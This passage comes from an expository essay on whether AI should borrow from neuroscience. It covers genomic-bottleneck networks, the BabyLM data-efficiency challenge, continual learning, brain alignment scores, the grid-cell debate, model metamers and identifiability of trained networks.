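Some of Zador's other claims have held up poorly. He wrote in 2019 that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and that scaling up current methods seemed unlikely to be enough to match even simple animals. Language models have since far surpassed four-year-olds in both language and reasoning. But they did so by training on ever more data, so his point about how efficiently animals learn still stands.

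### Networks grown from small genomes

Zador's group later built an artificial version of the bottleneck. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network, the genome, to generate the weights of a large one. Each unit in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that guide growing nerve fibres. To set the weight between units $i$ and $j$, the genome takes their labels $b_i$ and $b_j$ and computes

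$$w_{ij} = g(b_i, b_j)$$

The same small function $g$ produces every weight in a layer. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The large network trains briefly on its task.
2. The genome learns to reproduce the large network's new weights as well as it can.
3. The genome's approximate weights replace the originals, and the cycle starts again.

The large network for recognizing handwritten digits had 636,010 weights and biases and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A genome with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced a network that was 94% accurate before the network itself was trained. A genome with 613 parameters produced one that was 79% accurate. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome had encoded where each weight belonged as well as how large the weights tended to be.

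A nine-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, also still worked after compression. With 92 times fewer parameters, it started at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training.

The networks started at a higher level but, to the researchers' surprise, then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that level from random weights. Producing the genome had also required the training images, so no data was saved overall. An inherited starting point saves data only if many learners share it or if it helps with new tasks.

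The evidence on new tasks is mixed. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. A genome trained on CIFAR-10 cut training on photographs of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but copying all the original weights worked just as well. The genome did better than copying when the researchers transferred only the early layers. With the first layer alone, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. Early layers detect simple features that are useful for many kinds of image, so one would expect a short general rule to work there.

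Compression also discouraged some unwanted ways of moving. In HalfCheetah, the simulated running task, ordinary networks often learned to earn a good reward by sliding along on the animal's back or tumbling on its head. Networks from a genome 4.9 times smaller ran normally. Under 50% stronger gravity, these networks adapted much faster than networks that started from a full copy of the original weights, which first had to unlearn the sliding and tumbling.

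*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to memory tasks. One task was to report whether the last $n$ digits in a stream of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. The network grew by adding copies of a small module as $n$ increased, and a genome generated the connections from each module to the next. The number of trained parameters hardly grew, whereas learning these connections directly adds 6,400 weights per module when each module has 80 neurons. The resulting networks were also more robust to random changes to their weights when the modules were small.

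These results make it plausible that a short set of rules can build a capable network. Larger networks should be easier to compress, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label but quadruples the number of possible connections. But Hamidi and colleagues measured the difficulty of the task a network solved per trained parameter, not the number of examples it needed to learn. Neither group tested a language model, and Shuvaev and colleagues did not try to compete with the best existing methods.

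### BabyLM

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has tested how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words in the main track, Strict, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The official Strict dataset includes about 29 million words of speech to children, and most of the rest comes from children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopedia articles.

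In 2024, models that went over the data more times tended to do better. Children do not hear all the language of their childhood repeated hundreds of times, so from 2025 the organisers also limited the total text a model could read, counting repeats, to ten times the size of each collection. They do not limit computation, and Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, doubt that the entries use more computation than a child's brain does.

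The tests cover grammar, understanding and knowledge of the world. In one grammar test, the model must give a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". Since 2025 the organisers have also scored how closely the models resemble people, for example whether people read more slowly at words the model rates as unlikely.

The table lists the winners for language tasks in the text-only tracks up to 2025.

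| Year and track | Winner | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, both sizes | ELC-BERT | Each layer chooses how much to use the output of every earlier layer |
| 2024, both sizes | GPT-BERT | One network learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words |
| 2025, 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | The network learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden |
| 2025, 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Training hides the words that the network finds hardest to predict |

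All four are the kind of change to a network or its training task that engineers make anyway. GPT-BERT, whose double victory is reported in *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025), combines the training methods of two well-known families of language model. The fill-in task also doesn't clearly resemble how children learn, since a listener has to follow a sentence before hearing how it ends.

Ideas from research on children have done less well. The most popular approach in 2025 was curriculum learning, which moves from simple text to harder text, much as adults speak more simply to small children. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that new training tasks and network designs again beat curriculum learning. No 2025 winner in the 100-million-word track beat the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limits.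 The best version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0 on language tasks, compared with 58.4 for Simple Diffusion.

The organisers also tried to give models some of what children get besides words. One track supplied images with captions, and another let the model learn from a larger model's feedback, as a child might from a parent. The winning model in the feedback track wrote endings for stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winning model slightly outperformed its track's baseline, but Gul and colleagues report that no feedback model beat the models in the Strict track and no image model beat the organisers' baselines. In 2026 the organisers merged both tracks into the text-only ones.

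This is weak evidence that sight and conversation don't help. The image track received only one entry in 2025, and the prepared image data may have limited the models' performance. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling objects.

In The Transmitter's essay *The BabyLM Challenge*, a researcher who took part in 2024 is more positive about borrowing from children, writing that results so far suggest some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning. That is compatible with the list of winners, because an idea can help a little and still lose to a better training task. But teams have had several years to find a large benefit in such ideas, and engineering changes keep winning. The pattern also held in Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) attracted 18 teams, and the winners of all three tracks used encoder-only networks, the standard design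 for filling in hidden words.

An AI system had the highest public score in the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, describe how Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system at Zhejiang University, planned the experiments, ran them and developed the methods. Its best model averaged 42.25 over nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. (The workshop gives its awards separately.)

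One of Qiushi Engine's ideas, which came from experiments on neural networks, was to make shortcuts harder to use. Suppose a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, and the model later has to say where the key is. A model that has only learned to associate keys with drawers will still predict most ordinary sentences well, so training does little to teach it to follow the move. Qiushi Engine hid more of the nearby words, which forced the model to use information from earlier in the text, and added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text. Together with the rest of the final training stage, these changes raised the score slightly, from 42.02 to 42.25.

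Language models can learn a lot of grammar from a child-sized amount of text. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the 2023 winners outperformed Llama 2, a model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, on the challenge's own tests. In 2025 some entries did about as well on grammar as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. An ordinary transformer therefore doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of the grammar that these tests cover, and the ratio of 270,000 greatly overstates the gap for that part of language.

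The gap is much wider on other tasks. Entries in 2025 fell short of people on language understanding. Charpentier and colleagues also found that the models could not reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt, and they cite research suggesting that the circuits for this appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. On a 2026 test of everyday physical sense, the top ten public entries in the smaller track scored between 36 and 41, while random guessing would score 37.5. Ten million words may be too few for a model to learn how objects behave, whereas a child doesn't have to learn this from words.

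Since 2026, the rules have let a team in either text track use a larger model to write training text, as long as the student model's total stays within the limit. This leaves a gap, because the larger model may have been trained on trillions of words, and the student can benefit from them indirectly. Parents also know far more language than their children, but no parent has encountered that many words.

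### Learning without forgetting

Children learn one thing after another without going back over everything they have heard, and without the catastrophic forgetting that afflicts ordinary networks.

Elastic weight consolidation, the method modelled on mouse synapses, is an attempt to prevent such forgetting. While a network learns a new task, the method minimises

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i k_i\,(w_i - w_i^{*})^2$$

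where $w_i^{*}$ is the value of a weight after the old task and $k_i$ is large if changing that weight would greatly alter the network's old answers. Suppose a weight was 0 after the old task, and the new task alone has a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$, which is lowest at 2. The combined loss is lowest at $w = 2/(1+k)$. An important weight with $k = 9$ moves only to 0.2, while an unimportant one with $k = 0.1$ moves to about 1.8.

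Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias compared elastic weight consolidation with plain training in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019). Their networks learned handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. When the networks were given the pair each test digit came from, plain training reached 87% accuracy and elastic weight consolidation nearly 99%. When they had to choose among all ten digits without that information, both methods scored 20%, the score for recognizing only the last pair.

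The protected weights preserve the network's ability to tell 0 from 1, but it never trains on a 1 and a 2 in the same task, so it doesn't learn to tell those apart. Replay solves this by mixing old digits with new ones. A network trained on a second network's imitations of earlier digits reached 91% on the harder test. A method that kept 2,000 real images reached about 95%, close to the 98% of a network that learned all ten digits together.

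The synapse-based method beat plain training in the easy case but did no better in the hard one. The version of replay that worked best kept some of the old data. Language model developers can easily do that, so forgetting is less of a problem for them than for developers of robots with little storage or assistants that aren't allowed to keep users' data.

### Flapping Airplanes

Investors have begun to put large sums into closing the data gap. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded by the brothers Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, launched in January 2026 with $180 million. It was two months old and had 11 staff, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026), and it put off seeking customers to concentrate on research. By October it had raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping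 Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026). It still had no product. The valuation reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence that the laboratory has found a better way to learn.

*Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, by Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describes the aim as building models "inspired by the data efficiency of biology". This makes the brain's data efficiency a target without requiring anyone to copy its spikes, dendrites or learning rules. Zador would expect this approach to fall short. He grants that aeroplanes fly faster and farther than birds, but points out that no plane can dive into the water to catch a fish. He argues that a machine able to do everything people do will have to share the brain's design principles. Language models already do many of the things people do without sharing most of the brain's design, so his argument now applies better to physical skills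 than to language.

Language models train on more words than a person encounters in a lifetime, but by LeCun's estimate a four-year-old has already taken in more bytes through its eyes than there are in Qwen3's training text. *Better Wings*, from another investor, GV, therefore overstates the case when it says that the industry trains models on more data than a person perceives in a lifetime.

The founders' plans might save data only by using more computation. Smith suspects that data-efficient models could be larger than today's, and cites the human brain as a precedent. The brain has about a million synapses for every word a child hears by adolescence, although most of them serve purposes other than language. By comparison, Chinchilla had one weight for every 20 training tokens.

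Making a transformer larger would not make up for the lack of text if it were trained in the usual way. If the scaling law fitted to Chinchilla's family of models holds for so little text, even an infinitely large model that read 100 million words once would have a loss of about 3.9, twice Chinchilla's. That loss is equivalent to choosing the next token from nearly 50 equally likely options, compared with seven for Chinchilla. The laboratory would need a method that learns more from each word.

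Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outpace the supply of both data and chips. If the better method also needs a much larger network, as Smith suspects, it would ease the data shortage but could worsen the chip shortage. The laboratory is also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips to get more work out of each one, a part of its plan that is not based on the brain.

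## Do networks designed without biology end up resembling brains?

Engineers would not need to imitate the brain if networks trained only to perform well came to work like brains anyway. This kind of convergence happens in evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes, because focusing light through a lens onto a sheet of receptors is one of the few ways to form a sharp image. If there are similarly few ways to recognise objects or predict words well, good networks will arrive at the brain's solutions without any biological constraints.

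Hassabis and colleagues suggested that resemblance to the brain could also serve as a check on a finished design. Gershman would treat neuroscience as one more benchmark, useful for choosing between algorithms that do about equally well on engineering tests when the goal is human-like intelligence. He calls a match with the brain neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm, and warns against reducing the brain to a single number that researchers can optimise. Much of the evidence for convergence nevertheless consists of such numbers, called brain alignment scores.

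### How a brain alignment score works

Researchers usually calculate the score in five steps:

1. They show a person or an animal many images and record how each neuron, or each small volume of a brain scan, responds.
2. They give the network the same images and record the activity of one layer.
3. Using most of the images, they fit a linear map, which gives each unit in the layer a weight so that the weighted sum matches the neuron's response.
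4. They use the map to predict the responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
5. They divide by the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach, given that a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image.

With $\hat{y}$ for the predictions, $y$ for the recordings and $c$ for the ceiling, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{corr}(\hat{y},\,y)}{c}$$

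Suppose the layer has two units. One image gives them activities of (1, 0) and makes the neuron fire 4 spikes, and another gives (0, 1) and 2 spikes. The map that fits both images is four times the first unit's activity plus twice the second's. Three held-out images give (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the map predicts 8, 6 and 4 spikes. The neuron fires 7, 3 and 5, which have a correlation of 0.5 with the predictions. If the noise ceiling is 0.8, the score is 0.5/0.8, or 0.63. Some researchers square both correlations to get the share of explainable variance, so they would report the same match as 0.25/0.64, or 0.39.

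Martin Schrimpf and colleagues launched Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, in 2018. It combines several neural and behavioural tests of object recognition, according to *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023). CORnet-S, an early leader, has four stages named after successive areas along the brain's visual pathway: V1, where many cells respond to edges; V2; V4; and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where cells respond to whole objects.

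Representational similarity analysis is a common alternative that needs no fitted map. Researchers measure how much the brain's responses to each pair of images differ, do the same for the network, and then correlate the two sets of differences.

### Results for vision and language

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks that recognised objects better also predicted the responses of IT neurons better, although nobody had trained them on brain data. The order of processing matches too. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* compares vision networks with brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes. Early visual areas matched the networks' shallow layers best, and an object-sensitive region further along matched the deepest layers best.

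The match doesn't depend much on the particular design. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures with human IT responses to 62 images of objects. All nine predicted the responses well after they had been trained and the researchers had reweighted their features to fit the brain data. This favours convergence, but it also makes the score less useful to engineers, who can't use it to choose between designs that all do well.

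For language, Murray points to a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues in which transformers predicted nearly 100% of the variance in brain activity. The researchers had divided by the noise ceiling, so the figure refers to the variance that any model could explain. It is still high, but part of it may come from how researchers split the data. Brain activity drifts slowly, so two moments close together in a recording look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers randomly assign moments to fitting and testing, a model can score well by exploiting this drift. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues built a model with information about timing but none about language. With random splits, it predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

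A high score also doesn't establish that the network and the brain use the same mechanism. Murray looked for conclusive evidence that the brain implements attention, the transformer's central operation, and was surprised to find none.

### Larger models

Better models tend to match the brain more closely. *Alignment between Brains and AI*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compares 630 models, ranging from 1.33 million to 72 billion weights, with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The correlation between a model's performance and its alignment with the brain was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models, so performance accounts for about 79% of the variation in alignment among the language models and 28% among the vision models. Because the people were looking at photographs, the language result concerns the meaning of what they saw and doesn't test whether models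 process sentences as people do.

The effect of size is hard to isolate by comparing existing models, because large ones differ from small ones in many other ways. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained their own family of vision transformers and varied the size, the amount of training and the type of image separately. All three affected how closely the models matched the brain. The largest models, trained the longest on the kind of photographs people take, matched it best. The models matched the sensory areas early in training, but matched the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, only after seeing far more images.

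Other results point the opposite way. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Drew Linsley and colleagues used recordings from monkeys and found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in inferotemporal (IT) cortex. Brain scans average over many neurons, so a network could match the coarse pattern in a scan and still miss what single cells do. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed language models of eight sizes through training. Alignment with the brain's language areas rose while the models were learning grammar and rose much less as they later learned knowledge and reasoning. Once the researchers controlled for the number of features available to the linear map, a model's size did not reliably predict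 its alignment.

In a competition on mouse vision, performance and resemblance to the brain also diverged. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes a small convolutional network that scored 95.4% on a test of robust behaviour but ranked only 13th at predicting the activity of the mice's neurons. Much larger residual networks ranked highest at predicting neurons, but most of them scored 89 to 91% on behaviour.

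Resemblance is weakest near the start of the visual pathway, where networks trained end to end describe areas V1 and V2 worse than some older hand-built models do. In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2024) instead trained each layer of these early stages separately, on a task suited to the size of its receptive fields. No errors were sent back from later layers, a restriction that biologists would find more plausible, and the resulting network matched V2 better than earlier models with the same architecture.

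### Grid cells

The longest dispute about convergence is over navigation. As a rat walks around a room, each grid cell in its entorhinal cortex fires at many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells belong to a handful of groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices differ only in position, but spacing varies between modules.

Animals apparently use grid cells to keep track of their position as they move (path integration). *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing one type of receptor from mice disrupted their grid cells but spared other cells that respond to location. The mice became worse at path integration.

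From 2018, several groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units that had not been built in. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found that hexagonal grids appeared when the units' activity could not be negative. The task and this one mild constraint seemed to be enough to produce one of the brain's more unusual codes.

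Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those had any grid-like units, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). The researchers mostly tested settings close to those that had produced grids in earlier work, so a wider search would probably have found grid-like units in a smaller share of networks.

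The result depended on how the network had to report its position. Grids did not appear when it gave coordinates, or when each output unit had to respond most at one place and less with distance, following a bell curve. They appeared when each output unit also had to be suppressed in a ring around its place:

$$f(d) = e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the unit's place, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$ set the widths of the central peak and the surrounding dip, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the dip. With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres and $\alpha = 0.25$, the target is 0.75 at the unit's place, roughly zero 24 centimetres away and −0.07 at 36 centimetres. Such a target favours patterns that repeat at a particular distance. When the researchers widened the target, the spacing of the grids grew with it, so the spacing reflected the width they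 chose and could not count as a prediction about the brain.

The target was also unrealistic. It stands in for place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations, but real place cells have no suppressed ring. Many fire at several locations, and the areas where they fire vary in size. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units several firing locations and a range of firing-area sizes, the networks tracked their position as accurately as before but had no grid cells. Almost no run produced more than one module.

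Sorscher's group replied that their theory had already explained which targets produce grids, and that the effect was robust. Their evidence covered target widths of 11 to 13 centimetres. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues repeated the test with target widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and networks as large as Sorscher's. They again found that small changes could make the grids disappear. They also objected that the theory describes the targets rather than path integration, because a network that receives no information about movement can learn grids from the same targets.

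Dorrell and Whittington don't think sensitivity to settings is fatal, because the brain could use the settings that work. The missing ring worries them more, but they conclude that path integration explains an important part of the code. Networks that only have to represent position efficiently may develop lattices, but these point in different directions, whereas the lattices in a real module are aligned. Alignment makes path integration easy because, if all the cells in a module share one lattice, the active cell and a step north determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is.

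For a network to develop several modules, the objective must also stop rewarding it for separating places it can already tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, one from their own group and one from Schaeffer's. Every successful model they review also includes biological constraints, usually a limit on activity and a ban on negative firing rates or weights. So networks do develop grid cells, but only after researchers have given them some of the brain's limits. This is better evidence that constraints help explain brains than that engineers can do without those constraints.

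Even networks that develop clear grid patterns may not use them as the brain does. In standard recurrent networks, units that respond in parallel bands across the floor do the path integration, and it can continue without the grid units. Animals instead appear to rely on cells whose grid responses also depend on the direction of movement.

The dispute also cast doubt on alignment scores. Networks of this kind had predicted the activity of mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, although they had few grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the linear map deserves the credit, because it can fit almost anything if the network's activity is varied enough. They measured variety with the participation ratio,

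$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Four equal variances give $D = 4$, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.7. Networks with a higher $D$ had higher scores, and two other groups found the same pattern in monkey vision and human hearing. That doesn't prove the scores are empty, since the brain's own activity may be highly varied, in which case a good model should be varied too.

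Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, told the McGovern Institute that predicting something nobody has yet observed is a real test of a network. Reproducing a known result is less surprising, he said, because researchers can adjust so many settings until it appears.

### Controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue more broadly in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that networks, including those with high alignment scores, fail many of the experiments psychologists use to study how people see. These experiments change one feature of an image at a time. The scores don't reflect these failures because the scores mostly come from sets of images in which many features vary together. Photographs of aeroplanes, for example, usually include sky. A neuron that responds to wings and a unit that responds to blue backgrounds would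 be active for the same photographs, including the held-out ones, so the unit would seem to predict the neuron. An experimenter could tell them apart by putting the aeroplane on grass.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a standard residual network chose it about 22% of the time.

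Bowers's paper appeared with many replies. James DiCarlo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Brain-Score, answered that a science of vision needs models that can take any image as input and a common set of tests for comparing them. They added that psychologists' experiments can join those tests, and that no rival model yet does better across the whole set. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so a failure counts against one network and not against the approach. The argument is reasonable, but it also implies that a success counts for only one network, while claims about convergence concern networks in general.

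Some of the failures have shrunk. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported a network that chose shape over texture 87% of the time. They achieved this with a larger model and more data, without copying human vision.

Other differences remain. People can easily pick out a line of separate dashes among scattered ones if the line is fairly straight, but find it harder as the line curves. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* reports that training on ImageNet improves networks at this task, but that it is unclear what, other than training on such displays, would make curved lines harder for them as they are for people. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* finds that networks trained without labels reproduce several properties of the brain's face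 and scene areas. However, the networks' responses changed too much with image size, even though training had included crops covering 8% to 100% of an image.

Borrowing from biology sometimes helps with such tests. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* describes networks trained on simple figures that they could classify by shape or by another cue, such as colour. In one experiment, only a network whose units compete with their neighbours, as cells in the cortex do, learned to use shape. This network still relied on texture when trained on other figures, which were filled with stripes.

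### Model metamers

Metamers are different inputs that produce the same response, so they can show what a network ignores. The term comes from colour vision, where a pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green light can look identical because they excite the eye's receptors equally. Similarly, a network unit that adds two pixels outputs 4 for both (3, 1) and (0, 4), so a later layer that depends on this unit cannot distinguish the two pairs.

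Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated such images, and sounds, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They started from noise and adjusted it to minimise

$$\lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is a natural image, $x'$ is the adjusted noise and $h$ is the activity of a chosen layer. They stopped when the layer responded to both in nearly the same way and the network gave both the same label. If the network had learned to ignore the same differences as people do, people should have recognised the new image too.

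People usually recognised metamers made from early layers, but those made from late layers often looked like noise to them. The same was true of CORnet-S, the network laid out like the visual pathway, and of networks trained without labels. Other networks also generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers, so each network had learned to ignore some differences that it did not need to ignore for the task. A network's alignment score was a poor predictor of whether people could recognise its metamers.

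Feather and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to resist adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool them. This made the metamers easier for people to recognise, although a gap remained. One could fairly defend a model meant only to predict responses to photographs by objecting that neither brains nor networks encounter such images outside a laboratory. But that objection does not support the claim that networks and brains have found the same solution, since the same solution would work the same way on strange images.

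Convergence may therefore be only partial. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* cites evidence that vision networks share a common structure despite differences in design and training, and that this structure matches human visual cortex better than the features peculiar to individual networks do. The metamers come from those peculiar features. An engineer using resemblance as a check would do better to look at what many networks share than at any single network's score.

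### Alignment before training

If alignment came only from learning a task, an untrained network should have little of it. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (Nature Machine Intelligence, November 2025). They built convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks with random weights, made the last layer much wider, and fitted linear maps from that layer's activity to recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people.

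All three designs improved with width, but the convolutional networks improved far more. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that some of them rivalled a trained AlexNet at predicting the activity of IT neurons in monkeys. On human brain scans, the best came close to AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70% of its performance in higher visual areas.

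A wide layer gives the linear map more features to combine, which is the problem Schaeffer and colleagues had raised. But transformers and fully connected networks of the same width matched the brain much less well, so width cannot be the whole explanation. Kazemian and colleagues also scrambled the positions of the pixels, so that each filter covered scattered points instead of one patch. This worsened the match to the brain, even though the number of weights stayed about the same. Removing the nonlinearity also worsened the match, and extra width then no longer helped.

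Two other results also suggest that learned filters matter less than one might think. *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* describes a network that uses fixed wavelet filters, which respond to edges and ripples of set sizes and angles, and learns only how to combine them. It predicted human responses to scenes about as well as an ordinary trained network. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports a search for the convolutional designs that best matched the brain. With random weights, the selected designs scored higher than trained classifiers. However, the search used brain data to choose the designs, so it did not show that networks can score highly without being selected for their match to the brain.

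Small choices in method can change how trained and untrained networks compare. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network had a correlation of 0.053 with human V1, compared with 0.022 for the same network after backpropagation. Both correlations are tiny, and they were measured using images 224 pixels wide, although the trained version had learned from images 32 pixels wide. When the test images were also 32 pixels wide, training made no difference to the correlation with V1.

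Bonner hopes that starting from the right design could greatly speed up learning in AI, but his experiment doesn't test this. A simple classifier trained on the features of the team's best untrained network recognised scenes far less accurately than the trained AlexNet, so most of the capability came from training. A network can therefore resemble the visual cortex and still recognise scenes poorly.

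Brains may also get part of their organisation from structure that is in place early. Two-month-old babies already have distinct brain responses to different categories of object, according to *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, though two months of visual experience could account for some of this.

Convolutional networks are also a poor test of whether networks come to resemble brains independently, because their designers borrowed local receptive fields from the visual cortex. Transformers are a better test because nobody modelled them on the visual cortex. In Kazemian's experiment, untrained transformers matched it poorly. Raugel and colleagues found that the transformers they trained matched it better as training included more photographs. A network can therefore learn from data some of the resemblance that convolution builds in, but only with a great many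 images.

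## Is brain-inspired design needed for deeper understanding?

Some critics accept that building networks to pass tests produces capable systems, but object that it can't explain intelligence. Engineers can stop once a network passes, whether or not anyone knows how it gets its answers. They choose designs by their scores, and training adjusts billions of weights to improve a similar score, so nothing in the process favours the brain's method or any method a person could follow. After decades of such work, we might have machines that prove theorems and still not know what intelligence consists of. By contrast, researchers who build a model from the brain's parts make claims about those parts that experiments can refute.

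In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Zador (2026) compares AI's predictions about the brain to epicycles, which astronomers relied on for a thousand years. Ancient astronomers modelled each planet as moving on a small circle whose centre moved along a larger one. Enough circles can reproduce almost any repeating path, so the model's accurate predictions were no evidence that the circles existed.

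The argument that deeper understanding requires brain-inspired design is strongest when the goal is to understand the brain, and weaker when the goal is to understand intelligence in general or a particular trained network.

### Many networks for one task

A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parts fits the data. Task performance alone does not make a neural network identifiable, because many networks can do the same task in different ways.

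Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a clear case in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do, so that 10 + 5 = 3 on a clock with 12 numbers. Some networks placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles. Others found the point halfway between the two numbers and worked out the answer from its direction. For 2 and 4, the halfway point lies towards 3, and doubling that gives 6. Both kinds of network learned the task, so their accuracy could not show which method they used. Their confidence could. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other, such as 10 and 5, the halfway point falls near the centre of the circle and its direction is hard to read. (Real networks use several circles at once to get round this.)

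Whittington and Dorrell cite an even simpler case, a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, which computes $y = W_2W_1x$. For any matrix $A$ that has an inverse,

$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1) = W_2W_1$$

so a network with quite different weights and hidden activity can give the same output for every possible input. With one unit per layer, the weights (2, 2), (1, 4) and (8, 0.5) all multiply the input by 4. More examples of the task can't separate them, because they never disagree.

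Penalising large weights removes most of this freedom. If training also minimises $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the three networks have penalties of 8, 17 and 64.25, and 8 is the lowest possible for any pair of weights that multiplies the input by 4. In wider networks the hidden activity can still rotate, since a rotation changes what each unit does but not the total penalty. But minimising the penalty fixes the distances between the network's responses to different inputs, so two networks that do the same thing also represent their inputs in the same way. Brains have a reason to keep weights small, because strong synapses and frequent spikes use energy.

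Requiring firing rates to be non-negative can also remove the rotations. Suppose two neurons must represent two independent quantities, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, it needs a baseline of 1 to avoid negative rates, and the neurons' average activities add up to 2. If they instead represent the sum and the difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to keep the signals equally strong, each signal can fall to −1.41 and needs a baseline of 1.41, so the total rises to 2.83. Saving energy therefore favours one quantity per neuron, as in the brain's grid cells and other specialised cells.

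This works only if the two quantities can be extreme at the same time. If their possible combinations fill a disc instead of a square, both arrangements need the same baseline. Whittington and Dorrell use this condition to explain when grid cells' patterns warp towards rewards.

Penalties on large weights can also determine which algorithm a network learns. In one task, a network must report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A third input also indicates the answer by taking a different value in each case. If the difference between these values is large, the network learns to use the third input and needs only two hidden units. If the difference is small, the network learns to ignore the third input and uses four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. Turning a difference of 0.1 into answers of −1 and 1 requires 20-fold amplification and therefore large weights. The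 activity of single units immediately shows which method the network learned.

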